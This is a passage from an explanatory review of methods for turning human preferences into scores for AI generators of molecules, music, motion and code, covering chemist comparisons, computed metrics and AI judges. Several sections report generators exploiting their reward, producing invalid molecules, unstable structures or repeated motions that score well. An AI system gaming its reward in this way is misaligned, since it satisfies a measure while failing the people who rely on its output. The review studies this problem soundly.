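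On the trial rounds, which were held out of training, AUROC levelled off at around 0.75 after the third batch. The team thinks the small number of trial pairs might explain this. The model may also have been approaching the limit set by disagreement between chemists. The 0.75 can't be compared directly with the accuracy ceiling for chemists who agree on two-thirds of pairs, because AUROC doesn't measure the share of choices predicted correctly.

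MolSkill scores correlated only weakly with the standard formulas chemists use. The strongest correlation, below about 0.4, was with QED, a drug-likeness formula based on properties such as size and polarity. The team concluded that the score captures something the formulas miss. The weak correlations aren't enough to show this, because random noise would also correlate weakly with every formula, but MolSkill also predicted the held-back answers better than chance.

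An independent test was less favorable to MolSkill. The Practical Cheminformatics blog post *Getting Inside the Mind of the Medicinal Chemist with Machine Learning* compared scores for four sets of about 2,000 molecules: marketed drugs, ordinary molecules from the research literature, molecules with suspect chemical groups, and odd structures that a chemist would say can't exist. MolSkill separated the first two sets from the others, but so did QED. A formula for ease of synthesis, which checks whether a molecule's parts are common in a large database, picked out the odd structures especially clearly. The blogger would probably not choose MolSkill over QED, which uses familiar properties and is easier to understand.

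In a reply under the post, MolSkill's developers said users should first remove molecules that fail Novartis's filters for problem groups, because the model's training data had included none. When they repeated the trial with filtered molecules, QED no longer distinguished odd structures from ordinary ones, but MolSkill did. The blogger answered that the original trial had used MolSkill the way a real project would. Both points are fair. MolSkill seems useful for molecules that have passed the filters, but its score means little for those that haven't.

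The team also used MolSkill to guide a program that repeatedly generated a batch of molecules and trained itself on the best-scoring ones. It produced sensible-looking molecules with typical drug features, but the team found it useful to stop or constrain the program near the edge of the range of scores in the data, about 9 points from zero. Beyond that, the molecules became strange and sometimes chemically invalid. The team thinks the program was exploiting the score in regions where the model had no training examples. MotionCritic's developers had capped its score for a similar reason. The team itself judged that MolSkill's molecules looked sensible, which is weaker evidence than a blind comparison by other chemists.

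### Testing the assumptions

A single score assumes that preferences are transitive, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. MolSkill's network therefore puts all molecules in one order, whether or not the chemists' preferences fit one. Its training data offers almost no way to check the assumption, which would take sets of three molecules that were all compared with each other. The 5,000 or so pairs came from a pool of 1.8 million molecules, so few molecules can have appeared even twice.

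Thurstone's students compared every pair, so their votes do contain such tests. In a direct comparison, 56% of them called homicide worse than rape, but rape ranked as more serious on the scale built from all the comparisons. Thurstone thought the data might be unreliable. If the 266 voters had been evenly divided, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in twenty, so one such case among 171 pairs is no surprise. A team that tests for circular preferences must also allow for chance, because choosing between each pair of three items by coin toss would produce a circle a quarter of the time.

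The assumption of one shared scale looks weaker. Thurstone warned that his method needs a group that is not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features. The Novartis chemists' repeated answers showed that they had lasting differences in taste. Choung and colleagues showed each pair to only one person, so they could not see which pairs the chemists disagreed on. The resulting score is a kind of average, which may be good enough for removing unattractive molecules from a list of thousands. Novartis projects were using it for that when the study appeared. It is less suitable for choosing between two unusual candidates.

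The assumption that impressions of every item have the same spread may also fail for unusual molecules. Suppose molecule A's usual value is 1 point above molecule B's. If the spread is 1 for both, A wins 76% of the time. If chemists' impressions of B have a spread of 3, A wins only 62% of the time. A scorer that assumes equal spreads would then put the two molecules 0.45 points apart instead of 1, so B would score closer to A only because chemists disagree more about it.

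The team also removed some of the pairs that chemists found hard. After the first trial round, chemists complained about "plague vs. cholera" pairs, in which both molecules contained groups known to be toxic, so the team applied Novartis's filters to all later molecules. It had already excluded pairs in which both molecules were very flexible or had many fused rings, because chemists might reject both. Agreement between chemists did not improve after the team added the filters (kappa fell from 0.40 to 0.32), although the second round also had different pairs and more chemists.

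Removing such pairs saves chemists from pointless choices, but it leaves the scorer with no examples of them, even though a generator can easily produce molecules of this kind. A "neither" button would have let chemists mark both molecules as unacceptable, and the pairs could have stayed in the data.

### Turning reactions into an objective

MolSkill learns one general set of preferences and applies it to new molecules. A drug project has more specific goals, and chemists often change them after seeing what a generator produces. They usually adjust the scoring formula by hand, run the generator again and look at the results. Several teams have tried to make this easier by letting a program update the objective from the chemist's reactions.

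*Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design* (Sundin, Voronov and colleagues, 2022) starts with a formula the chemist can already partly specify. The chemist lists the properties that matter, such as size and polarity, and guesses an acceptable range for each. Each property scores close to 1 inside its range and close to 0 outside it. The program raises each score to a power that reflects the property's weight, multiplies the results, and treats the product as the chance that the chemist will like the molecule. If two equally weighted properties score 0.9 and 0.1, the chance is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%.

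The chemist then marks molecules as good or not good, and the program shifts the ranges to fit the answers. One rejection doesn't show which property caused it, but after many answers only some ranges remain plausible. After 110 answers from a simulated chemist, the generated molecules scored clearly better. However, the simulated chemist judged molecules by a modified QED formula that depended on the same seven properties the program was adjusting. A real chemist may dislike something outside those seven properties, and no change to the ranges could capture that.

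Sundin and colleagues also tried learning a score from scratch. Each answer was an estimate of how likely a molecule was to act on a dopamine receptor in the brain, and the program predicted the answers for new molecules from their similarity to those already judged. The experiment compared ways of choosing the next molecule to show. Uncertainty sampling picks the molecule whose score is most uncertain. Thompson sampling randomly draws one set of scores that fits the answers so far and picks the molecule with the highest score in that set. It therefore explores uncertain molecules, but mainly those that might score highly.

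When a simulated chemist answered perfectly, Thompson sampling did best. It needed fewer than 70 answers for the generated molecules to reach an average score of 0.6 out of 1, according to a separate prediction model. With severe noise in the answers, it needed up to 190, and the methods no longer differed significantly. Choosing questions carefully is therefore less useful when the rater is inconsistent. In the ranges experiment, the methods did not differ significantly even at the start.

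A real chemist, one of the paper's co-authors, repeated this second experiment three times with 100 molecules each. The average score rose from 0.18 to 0.52. The best run went from 0.33 to 0.85, but one run did not improve because its randomly chosen starting molecules were poor. The chemist found the best run easier to judge because it contained more active molecules. The question was again a factual one about the receptor, so success does not show that the method can learn a chemist's taste.

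*Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation* (Nahal, Menke and colleagues, 2024) describes a later system in which chemists correct an existing prediction model. They confirmed or rejected the model's high scores and said how confident they were. The program then retrained the model on these answers before generating more molecules. In tests with both simulated and real chemists, the model's predictions came closer to those of a more reliable reference model.

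### Making the objective readable

A score learned from likes and dislikes can be as hard to inspect as the chemist's own intuition. *Towards Interpretable Models of Chemist Preferences for Human-in-the-Loop Assisted Drug Discovery* (Nahal, Heinonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a more interpretable model that uses each chemist's reactions to estimate the weight they give to ten familiar properties, including fat solubility, ease of synthesis and predicted activity. The weighted sum of these properties determines how likely the chemist is to like a molecule. The method assumes that most weights are close to zero unless the chemist's answers suggest otherwise, which gives each chemist a short list of criteria.

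Three chemists, all co-authors, rated 150 generated molecules from 0 to 100. The team converted the ratings to likes and dislikes at a cut-off of 50, which discarded the strength of each preference. The fitted weights matched how the chemists described their own reasoning. One who worried about odd structures had a high weight on suspect chemical groups, and another who cared about ease of synthesis had a high weight on that.

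This is a rather weak check. Chemists' accounts of their criteria are often unreliable, and the team fitted the weights to all the data, leaving no held-back answers to predict. The fitted weight on predicted activity was high for all three chemists, but they had seen that prediction on the screen beside each molecule, so they may have anchored on it rather than reached the same view independently.

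Chemists can also give readable criteria by marking parts of a molecule as good or bad. *Metis* describes an interface that lets them do this as well as like or dislike the whole molecule. The marks show some of the chemist's reasons, which a comparison alone leaves out. The program can build a reward directly from the marks, favouring the good parts, avoiding the bad ones and keeping new molecules fairly similar to those the chemist liked.

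*FRAGMENTA* (Suzuki, LaBarbera and colleagues, 2025) lets chemists explain what they want in ordinary language. One AI agent checks whether a comment is clear enough to act on. If it isn't, as with "Make it better", another agent asks a follow-up question, such as which property to change and by how much. Other agents add the answer to a list of what the chemist wants and rewrite the code that scores molecules. Usually, an AI engineer turns the chemist's comments into code and may misunderstand them.

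Two real chemists used the system for seven months in a cancer laboratory. It found 13 molecules with good docking scores, compared with 7 when engineers edited the objective by hand. A chemist who reviewed the results blind also thought the system's molecules were the most promising. However, the counts are so small that a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7 would happen about a quarter of the time if both methods were equally good. Docking scores are also computed estimates, which laboratory tests may not confirm.

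For public benchmarks, the team replaced the chemist with a language model. With its comments, 32% of the final molecules for one protein had good docking scores, compared with 28% without feedback, but the margins of error overlapped. For another protein, its comments did worse than simple yes-or-no feedback (18% against 21%, again with overlapping margins). The comments had favored general drug-like qualities and ruled out charged molecules, although about 40% of the known active molecules for that protein carry a charge. Clear instructions from a person or a model can thus make results worse if they are based on the wrong rule.

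### Giving the chemist control of the search

All these methods turn the chemist's reactions into a score that guides the search. *GEMS* (Robinson, Weissbach and colleagues, 2026) lets the chemist intervene in the search itself. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best molecules in a population and changes or combines them to make new ones. Between rounds, the chemist can delete or redraw molecules, choose which to combine, or change the scoring formula. A chemist who sees that a molecule would be unstable can remove it without writing a formula that explains why.

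Two scientists who tried the tool rated it 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness and 3.5 for intuitiveness. In a search for safer antioxidants, the team also compared one ordinary run with one that an expert steered. The ordinary run scored higher on the original formula because the expert had changed the formula along the way. But planning software found a way to make 65 of the expert's top 100 molecules, compared with 32 from the ordinary run. The expert's molecules were also more varied, with 20 core structures instead of 3.

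The ordinary run seems to have exploited its formula. Many of its molecules were single rings with many hydroxyl groups, which raise the predicted antioxidant activity but may make a molecule unstable. Three environmental scientists compared the two lists without knowing which was which and slightly preferred the expert's, though they were very unsure because few similar compounds have been tested. With only one run of each kind, the difference could also come from luck or that expert's skill.

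Robinson and colleagues have real users but no scorer that can apply an expert's judgment to the next project, so the expert has to watch each new search. This limits how many searches one person can guide. The team plans to train a preference model on what users delete, edit and keep. Such a model would save expert time, but it would have to infer the expert's reasons from those actions, since the expert never had to state them.

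## Measures computed without asking anyone

Expert time is scarce in all of these methods. A computed measure needs none of it, because a program scores the outputs. A developer can score a million molecules overnight, and the same molecule will get the same score each time, whereas a chemist's judgment may vary. But a consistent score may still have little to do with what people prefer.

Some computed measures apply a rule written by a person, such as a limit on a molecule's weight. Others measure how far a set of outputs is from a set of human-made works, such as recorded songs. A third kind uses a model trained for a different task, usually matching clips to descriptions.

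### Rules written down in advance

QED, the drug-likeness formula that the MolSkill team used for comparison, comes from *Quantifying the chemical beauty of drugs* (Bickerton and colleagues, 2012). It looks at eight properties, including weight, fat solubility, polarity and the number of suspect chemical groups. For each property, a curve based on drugs that people take by mouth gives a desirability d between 0 and 1. If all eight count equally,

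QED = (d₁ × d₂ × … × d₈)^(1/8)

A molecule with seven perfect values and one value of 0.1 gets a QED score of 0.75, the same as a molecule with 0.75 for every value. A chemist might reject the first and keep the second. QED measures how closely a molecule's overall properties resemble those of typical drugs, but it includes almost no information about how the atoms fit together. That may be why it could no longer distinguish odd structures from ordinary ones after MolSkill's developers filtered out the suspect chemical groups.

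The usual ease-of-synthesis score, from Ertl and Schuffenhauer (2009), breaks a molecule into small pieces, averages how common those pieces are among about a million known molecules, and subtracts penalties for complications such as unusual ring systems. This works because chemists have mostly made what is easy to make. But the score doesn't check whether any reaction can join the pieces, so a molecule with common pieces in an impossible arrangement may still score as easy to make.

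Code is usually scored with unit tests. Each test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the right answer. Tests catch mistakes that a reader would miss, but only on the inputs somebody tried. If a fault shows up on 1% of inputs, 20 random tests will miss it 82% of the time. Tests also don't check how the code is written, which is one reason maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed them.

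### Filters in place of a chemist

A chemical filter gives only a pass or a fail, but that is enough to make training pairs. Park, Sahni and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Optimization for Molecular Language Models*, used filters in place of a medicinal chemist's judgment. Their models write molecules as strings of text, much as a language model writes sentences. A molecule passed if it met four conditions:

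- It contained none of 91 unwanted patterns, such as reactive groups.
- It weighed between 300 and 600 daltons (a hydrogen atom weighs about one).
- It had fewer than two chiral centres, which are atoms whose neighbours can be arranged in two mirror-image ways.
- It had fewer than eight rings.

The team generated 100,000 molecules and trained the models with DPO, as if a chemist had preferred every molecule that passed to every one that failed. The pass rate rose from 52% to 93% for one model and from 53% to 87% for an older type of model, with almost no loss of variety.

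The models learned the rules, but no chemist judged the molecules. The rules would also exclude some excellent drugs. Metformin, the diabetes drug that Lowe admitted he would have crossed out, is too light at 129 daltons, and penicillin has too many chiral centres. The right limits can also differ between projects.

The pass rate also doesn't show which rules the models learned. They had started from a public collection of molecules weighing 250 to 350 daltons, so a model could pass far more often just by making its molecules slightly heavier.

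In a second experiment, Park and colleagues replaced the filters with a classifier trained on 3,485 laboratory measurements of activity against EGFR, a protein involved in cancer. The share of molecules that the classifier called active rose from 9% to 79% for the better model. This time the model's output became less varied, and nearly a quarter of its valid molecules were repeats, up from 7%. The team suspects that the model had too few active examples to learn from. They evaluated the new molecules only with the classifier that had labelled the training data, so the 79% doesn't show how many would work in a laboratory.

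### Distance from human-made examples

Nobody has a list of forbidden patterns for music. Developers can instead ask whether a generator's output resembles real music as a whole. They run every clip through a network that describes it with a long list of numbers, then compare the numbers for the generated clips with those for the recordings. The Fréchet distance does this by treating each collection as a bell curve with many dimensions:

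distance = |m₁ − m₂|² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Here m is a collection's average, and C is the matrix showing how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The trace is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. With only one number per clip, the formula reduces to (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², where s is the spread. The FID in the MotionCritic experiment is the version for motion, and the version for sound is called FAD.

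Suppose the one number is tempo, and the recordings average 120 beats per minute with a spread of 20. A generator that makes half its clips at 100 and half at 140 has the same average and spread, so its distance is zero. One that makes every clip at exactly 120 has a distance of 400, because its tempo never varies. The measure can therefore detect a generator that produces only a few safe outputs, which a rater comparing one pair of clips could not notice.

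The distance can't be used to judge which of two clips is better. A single clip has no spread, so the second term is always 400, and the clip with the tempo closest to 120 gets the better score. A thrilling song at 170 would score worse than a dull one at 120. A clip's effect on the score of a collection also depends on the other clips, since a fast clip reduces the distance if the others are too slow and increases it if they are too fast.

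The distance also doesn't measure whether a clip matches what the user asked for. If a generator gave every user somebody else's clip, the distance would stay the same because the collection of clips would be the same. Developers therefore use it to compare whole generators and need something else to label pairs.

### Matching clips to descriptions

A matching score does work on a single clip. CLAP, a common one for audio, consists of two networks that learned from sounds with written captions. One turns a sound into a list of numbers a, and the other turns a text into a list t. Training pulls each sound's list towards its own caption's and away from other captions'. The score for a new clip is the cosine of the angle between the lists:

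match = (a · t) / (|a| |t|)

The score is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It can detect features that captions usually mention, such as genre and instruments, but is unlikely to detect anything they leave out.

Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MR-FLOWDPO*, show what this can cost. When they trained a music generator on the CLAP score alone, the score rose from 0.33 to 0.38, but the beat became less steady. They measured steadiness by estimating the tempo in successive windows of 3.3 seconds and calculating how much it varied. The variation grew from 7.8 to 8.4 beats per minute. (Their measure is a stated rule with its own blind spot, since it would also penalise a pianist who slows down on purpose at the end of a phrase.)

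### A motion-retrieval model as the reward

Motion researchers also have models built to find the recorded movement that matches a description. *EasyTune* (Tan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) turned one into a reward for motion generators.

The team first trained the model further on its own mistakes. For each description, the model picked its ten best matches from a small batch of recordings. If the recording that belonged to the description was not among the ten, the team treated it as preferred to the model's top choice. This produces comparisons without raters, but some of them are wrong. A recording labelled "someone is walking forward" is a good match for "a human walks forward", yet it can be marked as the worse one. The team acknowledges that such pairs add noise. The extra training slightly raised the share of descriptions for which the right recording came first, from 67.6% to 69.3%.

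The motion generators are mostly diffusion models like MDM. Earlier methods scored the finished motion and traced the effect of each adjustment back through all the noise-removing steps. That takes a lot of memory, and the training signal fades before it reaches the earliest steps, which set the overall shape of the movement. EasyTune scores the unfinished motion after each step and adjusts the generator immediately. It reached a given reward in six minutes, while an earlier method took 44.

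The team checked the results with a separate model that matches motions to descriptions. It picked the right description for 48% of generated motions before training and 58% afterwards, but for only 51% of recordings of real people. The generated motions can hardly fit the descriptions better than the movements that people were describing. More likely, real people do other things as they walk, while the generator learned to produce the plainest possible walk.

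Five people also rated the motions for each of 100 descriptions, and they preferred the trained generator to the original for fit to the text, realism and smoothness. According to the appendix, however, they saw a version with a KL penalty to limit drift, while the version with the best published scores had no such penalty. Tan and colleagues also show what can happen if training goes on too long. Given a description of a person who stands up, lifts their right foot and sets it down, the generator produced someone who kept lifting the foot. The matching model had learned that the foot should go up, but not that it should go up only once.

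### Balancing three rewards for music

Developers often combine several measures because each misses something. Ziv and colleagues used three, including the CLAP score and a rating of production quality, which covers things like clarity and balance. The production-quality model was trained on human ratings, so it is a learned scorer.

The third measure was meant to catch music that wanders. It uses a network trained to fill in hidden stretches of recorded music, which compares each moment of a clip with 1,024 typical sounds. The score is high if every moment clearly resembles one of them. Very high scores went with silence and noise, so the team set an upper limit.

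The team then needed pairs of clips on which all three rewards agreed:

1. The original generator made 16 clips for each of 20,000 descriptions.
2. For each reward, the team calculated how far apart two clips for the same description usually were.
3. A pair qualified if the winner was ahead on one reward by more than 95% of those gaps, and ahead on the other two by more than the median gap.
4. The team kept 30,000 pairs for each reward in the leading role, or 90,000 in all, and trained the generator on them with DPO.

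Sixteen clips form 120 pairs, so the team kept fewer than 4% of the 2.4 million pairs it could have used. It discarded every pair on which the rewards disagreed, so it did not have to decide how to weigh steadiness against clarity, but this left the generator's training data with no examples of that trade-off.

Professional raters then compared the trained generators with the originals on 100 descriptions, with five raters per pair. In the table, +25 means the trained generator's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate.

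| | Small generator | Large generator |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners, overall preference | +25 (±12) | +17 (±10) |
| Listeners, audio quality | +12 (±12) | +43 (±11) |
| Listeners, fit to the description | +24 (±12) | +2 (±9) |
| CLAP score (higher is better) | 0.29 → 0.28 | 0.29 → 0.27 |
| Fréchet distance (lower is better) | 2.7 → 6.5 | 5.0 → 11.3 |

Training more than doubled both generators' Fréchet distance from the reference recordings (lower is better), yet listeners preferred the trained versions. A developer who relied on the distance would have rejected them. One possible reason is that the reference recordings vary in quality, so a generator that always sounds polished ends up further from them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the distance from a private set of high-quality recordings also doubled.

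CLAP scores also conflicted with listeners' judgments. Listeners thought the small generator followed descriptions much better after training, but its CLAP score fell slightly. Listeners may have judged the fit generously because they liked the sound. The two results also come from different sets of descriptions, because for the listening test the team removed descriptions that mentioned vocals or poor audio.

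Listeners heard only generators trained on all three rewards, so their votes can't show which reward helped. Much of the improvement may have come from the production-quality scorer, and therefore partly from human ratings.

### Four rewards for motion

Tan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *MotionRFT*, extended EasyTune from one reward to four and simply added them up:

total = match + similarity + 0.002 × preference + 0.002 × authenticity

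The first term measures how well the generated motion fits the description. The similarity term compares the generated motion with the recording for the same description, which keeps the generator close to its original data. The preference term comes from a scorer trained on the human comparisons in MotionPercept. The authenticity term comes from a classifier trained to distinguish real motions from generated ones.

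The weights matter more than the number of rewards. If the preference scores cover a range like MotionCritic's, a five-point improvement adds only 0.01 to the total, the same as raising the matching score from 0.70 to 0.71. Human preference is in the formula but has very little influence. The team says this is deliberate and treats preference and authenticity as secondary.

The four rewards, along with a new training schedule, reduced the Fréchet distance for one generator from 0.45 to 0.10, compared with 0.13 for EasyTune. The generator's motions for a given description also became less varied. The paper's user study compares the earlier EasyTune version with the original generator, so it can't show whether people would prefer the four-reward version to either.

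### Treating real examples as better

Developers who use the authenticity reward assume that a real recording is always better than a generated one. They can then treat every recording they own as the winner of a comparison, without anyone having to judge. EasyTune's practice pairs depend on a similar assumption, that the original recording fits its description better than any other.

The shortcut of assuming that real recordings are better than generated outputs works while the generated outputs are obviously worse. It fails when the recording is bad, and some of the real motions that MotionCritic scored lowest were faulty. Chen and colleagues avoided the assumption in their work on facial expressions by having raters score the real reaction alongside the generated ones, so the real one could receive a lower score.

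A classifier may tell real examples from generated ones by a trace that people never notice, and training the generator against it then removes the trace without improving anything a viewer can see. As generators improve, the classifier may find no difference at all. The classifier in *MotionRFT* was right about 92% of the time on motions in the most common format, but the other published figures imply that about 85% of its test clips had the same correct answer, so a program that always gave that answer would have been right about 85% of the time.

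### Which measures go with people's votes on code

Rule-based measures work better for code than for motion, and several can be combined. In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) suspected that programmers care about more than whether code works. For example, if a user asks for a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers with a loop, a function that calls itself instead would pass every unit test but not be what the user wanted.

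The team started from more than 800 rules in a Python style checker and ended up with 30 instructions, each with a program that checks whether code follows it. One instruction limits line length, and another limits the number of branches in a function. The team dropped instructions that a test model nearly always followed. It then added five instructions to each of about 2,200 existing programming problems and ran 31 AI models on them. When the models received all five at once, the share of programs that passed their unit tests fell by about 6% of its original value.

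To see which measure reflects preference, the team used LMArena, a public site where people vote between answers from two unnamed models. More than 800,000 votes on coding questions give each model a rating. Zhong and colleagues combined their two measures as

score = α × (instructions followed) + (1 − α) × (tests passed)

and looked for the α that made the scores correlate best with the ratings. The best α was always somewhere in between. On practical programming tasks it was 0.4 when they correlated the values themselves and 0.7 when they correlated the models' rank order. Taken alone, instruction-following went with the ratings better than correctness did on the practical tasks, by more than 0.1 in rank correlation. On contest problems, correctness did better.

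The best weight α can never do worse than correctness alone (α = 0) or instruction-following alone (α = 1), so only the size of the improvement is informative. Some of that improvement will be luck, because there are 31 models and α was chosen on the same ratings used to test it. A fairer test would choose α on some of the models and check it on the rest.

The ratings also apply to whole models rather than individual answers. A model that follows style instructions may be popular because it is careful in general, even among voters who never mentioned line length. The correlation is therefore useful for choosing between models, but it doesn't show that the combined score would pick the answer a programmer prefers in a single comparison, as a training signal must. The team did not train a model on the score.

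### Where a proof can settle the matter

Developers can use formal verification to check some properties of code without raters or sample inputs. They start with a specification, which states mathematically what the program must do. A person or an AI model then writes a proof that the program meets the specification for every input it covers, and a small program checks each step. If the checker accepts the proof, it doesn't matter who or what wrote it.

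Formal verification used to take too much work for nearly all software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI models that can write proofs reduce that work.

A proof guarantees only the properties in its specification. A program proven never to crash with a memory error could still return the wrong answer every time. A proof may also cover only inputs up to a set size.

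A person still has to judge whether the specification describes the right behavior. For example, a specification for a sorting program might say only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list could be proved to meet this specification. Someone has to notice that the specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Reading a specification is usually much quicker than reading the program, so proofs can save raters a lot of work on long code.

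Proof helps much less where people can't state their criteria. An engineer could prove that an animated figure's feet never sink through the floor, but that wouldn't show whether the walk looks natural. The formula that measures this sinking barely matched raters' choices.

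## AI models as judges

An AI judge needs only an instruction in ordinary language, whereas a proof or a formula requires someone to state the criterion exactly. The developer shows a general-purpose AI model two outputs and asks which is better, hoping that it learned something about what people like from the human writing in its training data. AI judges can also save money. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as labels from people.

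### From a prompt to a pseudo-label

Lee and colleagues at Google had the company's PaLM 2 model compare summaries of online posts. The prompt began with either a simple request to choose the better summary or detailed instructions like those given to human raters. Some prompts then included a few worked examples. The post and its two summaries came next, and the prompt ended with "Preferred Response=", which the model had to complete with 1 or 2.

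A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The team took the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescaled them so they added up to one, to show which option the model preferred and how strongly.

AI judges, especially small ones, tend to favour an output because of its position in the prompt. The team therefore asked about each pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. If the judge gives summary A 0.7 when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second, the average is 0.55. If the judge always gives 0.9 to whichever summary comes first, both summaries average 0.5, which is no preference. Averaging cancels the effect of position, but it can't show which summary is better if the judge went only by position.

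The average becomes a pseudo-label, and the scorer learns from it as if it came from a person. If q is the label for A, the penalty is

−q log σ(s_A − s_B) − (1 − q) log σ(s_B − s_A)

When a person votes for A, q is 1 and the penalty is the ordinary Bradley-Terry one, which keeps shrinking as the gap between the two summaries' scores widens in A's favour. When q is 0.55, the penalty is smallest at a gap of 0.20, so training teaches the scorer to give the two summaries nearly equal scores.

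Developers can also skip the scorer and have the judge rate each new output from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to a 7 and 0.4 to an 8, the score is the weighted average, 7.4. People preferred summaries from a model trained this way in 60% of direct comparisons with a model trained on a scorer that had learned from the same judge. The team suspects the scorer became outdated as the model's summaries changed.

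Changing the prompt did little to improve PaLM 2's agreement with human choices. Requiring it to explain its view before giving a verdict raised agreement from 76.1% to 77.5%. Worked examples didn't help when it judged summaries, and adding eight to a prompt with detailed instructions lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

### The origin of AI feedback

AI feedback began with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The team at Anthropic wanted to train a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label any. They wrote 16 principles, such as choosing the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". For each pair of answers, they picked one principle at random and had a language model use it to choose between them. They combined the resulting 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness to train a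 single model that scores answers.

Probabilities worked much better as labels than plain verdicts did. But when the judge reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and models trained on them gave more extreme answers. The team therefore limited the labels to between 40% and 60%, which keeps the score gap that best fits any pair's label below 0.41.

When trained too much, the chatbot became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve. Rewriting a principle is much easier than collecting another hundred thousand human comparisons.

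Lee and colleagues then compared AI and human feedback on the same tasks. People preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback to those of the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human feedback. When people compared the two trained models' summaries directly, they preferred each model's half the time. Raters also judged 88% of answers harmless from the chatbot trained on AI feedback, compared with 76% from the one trained on human feedback.

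PaLM 2 matched human choices on 78% of summary pairs, and the team noted that people agree with each other on 73–77%. That comparison is skewed in PaLM 2's favor because the team kept only the pairs on which the human rater felt highly confident, and those are probably easier to judge than average.

### Movement as a series of still pictures

Language models are well suited to judging summaries because they learned from text. A model that judges motion, music or molecules has to assess something that writing can only partly describe. Some models, such as Google's Gemini models, accept pictures or sound directly, but developers often have to convert an output into a form the judge can read, and the conversion may remove what people care about.

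*AToM* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted images, to judge generated human motion. A motion generator produced several motions for each of 5,276 descriptions, and the judge received the description with every eighth frame of the resulting video. For a sequence of three movements, the judge gave 5 points if all three appeared in the right order, 4 if they all appeared in the wrong order, and 3, 2 or 1 if one, two or all three were missing. Other rules covered the number of repetitions and whether every requested movement appeared.

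If the video runs at 20 frames a second, the judge gets one picture every 0.4 seconds. A hand that trembles five times a second would be at the same point of its swing in each picture and would look still. The raters for MotionPercept were told to reject this kind of jitter. The pictures are better suited to the questions Han and colleagues asked, since a squat usually lasts long enough to appear in several pictures, although rapid repetitions are harder to count.

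The team also tried combining all the frames into one large image, or overlaying the whole movement in a single picture. The generator did best when trained on labels from separate frames.

As a check, the team had GPT-4V judge 2,216 pairs of motions that people had already compared. It agreed with the human raters on 69.8% of the pairs, while a model that matches motions to descriptions agreed on 66.1%. Both rates are well above the 50% expected by chance, but the highest rate a model could reach depends on how often the raters agreed with one another.

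The team then trained the generator on pairs with clearly different scores, and 50 people compared its motions with those of the original generator. The trained version won 74% of comparisons on the order of movements, 70% on repetitions and 84% on completeness. The participants judged the same three qualities as GPT-4V, so their votes are weak evidence of whether the motion looked natural. On completeness, the trained generator's motions were further from real recordings than the original's (FID rose from 0.34 to 0.40).

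*MoDiPO* (Pappa, Collorone et al., 2024) also calls its labels AI feedback, but they come from two text-matching models rather than a prompted judge. These models, which are much like the one later used for EasyTune's reward, take the motion data directly as input, so no frames are lost, but they probably miss anything that captions leave out. After DPO training on their rankings, one generator's FID fell from 0.46 to 0.28. Its fit to the descriptions hardly changed, even though the models had ranked motions by fit. The paper reports computed measures and selected pictures, but no ratings by people. In one example, the description mentioned steadiness, and the trained generator made the figure walk on the spot, whereas the original generator had made it walk forward.

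### Newer judges of motion

Judges now get more careful instructions. *Video Models are Excellent Motion Models* (2026) uses Qwen3-VL, an open model that accepts video, as its judge. The judge receives two clips without the names of their generators and describes each one before comparing them. It then decides which follows the text better and, separately, which looks more natural, checking for faults such as sliding feet, floating, jitter and stiffness. Asking about both avoids a weakness of MotionCritic, whose raters judged only naturalness.

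Better instructions can't make up for details a model fails to detect. *NextMotionQA* (2026) reports that current vision-language models are weakest at identifying which body part moves when. An animator would need this information to say what is wrong with a walk.

Recent checks of AI judges against people are encouraging but limited. *T2MBench* (2026) had five people score 50 motions from one generator, then compared their average scores with scores from six AI models. GPT-5.2 came closest, measured by average absolute difference. But a judge that gave every motion a middling score could do quite well by that measure without being able to tell good motions from bad.

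*Open-UniMo* (2026) describes a test with five volunteers where the judge ranked motion models in nearly the same order as the people did. As with the public ratings of code models, agreement on how to rank whole models doesn't show that the judge is right about single outputs. A developer who wants to replace human raters would have to test the judge on single outputs too.

### Molecules written as text

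Chemists usually work with drawings, but a language model often gets a molecule as a line of characters called SMILES. Aspirin is written CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O. Each letter is an atom, and the two 1s mark the atoms that join to close the ring. Those two atoms are bonded to each other, but the text puts four others between them. The string keeps every atom and bond, whereas frames taken from a video can leave things out. But a model acting as judge has to work out the molecule's shape from the string, while a chemist can see it at a glance in a drawing.

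Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025), in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, tested whether language models share chemists' taste. They took 1,000 of the molecule pairs that Novartis chemists had judged for MolSkill, wrote the molecules as SMILES, and asked the models what the chemists had been asked: which molecule in each pair they would follow up. Many models did no better than guessing.

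Disagreement between the chemists cannot explain this. Their agreement in the trial rounds suggests that a model could match at most somewhere between 66% and 82% of their answers. A model whose score on 1,000 pairs is statistically indistinguishable from chance probably matches no more than about 53%. MolSkill's success at predicting held-back answers also shows that the chemists' choices followed a pattern a model could learn.

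The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, correctly answered nearly twice as many of 236 other questions as the best of 19 human experts, so the models didn't lack chemical knowledge in general. But it was right only 22% of the time when it had to predict how many signals a molecule would produce in a standard laboratory measurement. That task depends on seeing the molecule's symmetry, and the models had only a text string describing the molecule, without the drawing that the human experts had.

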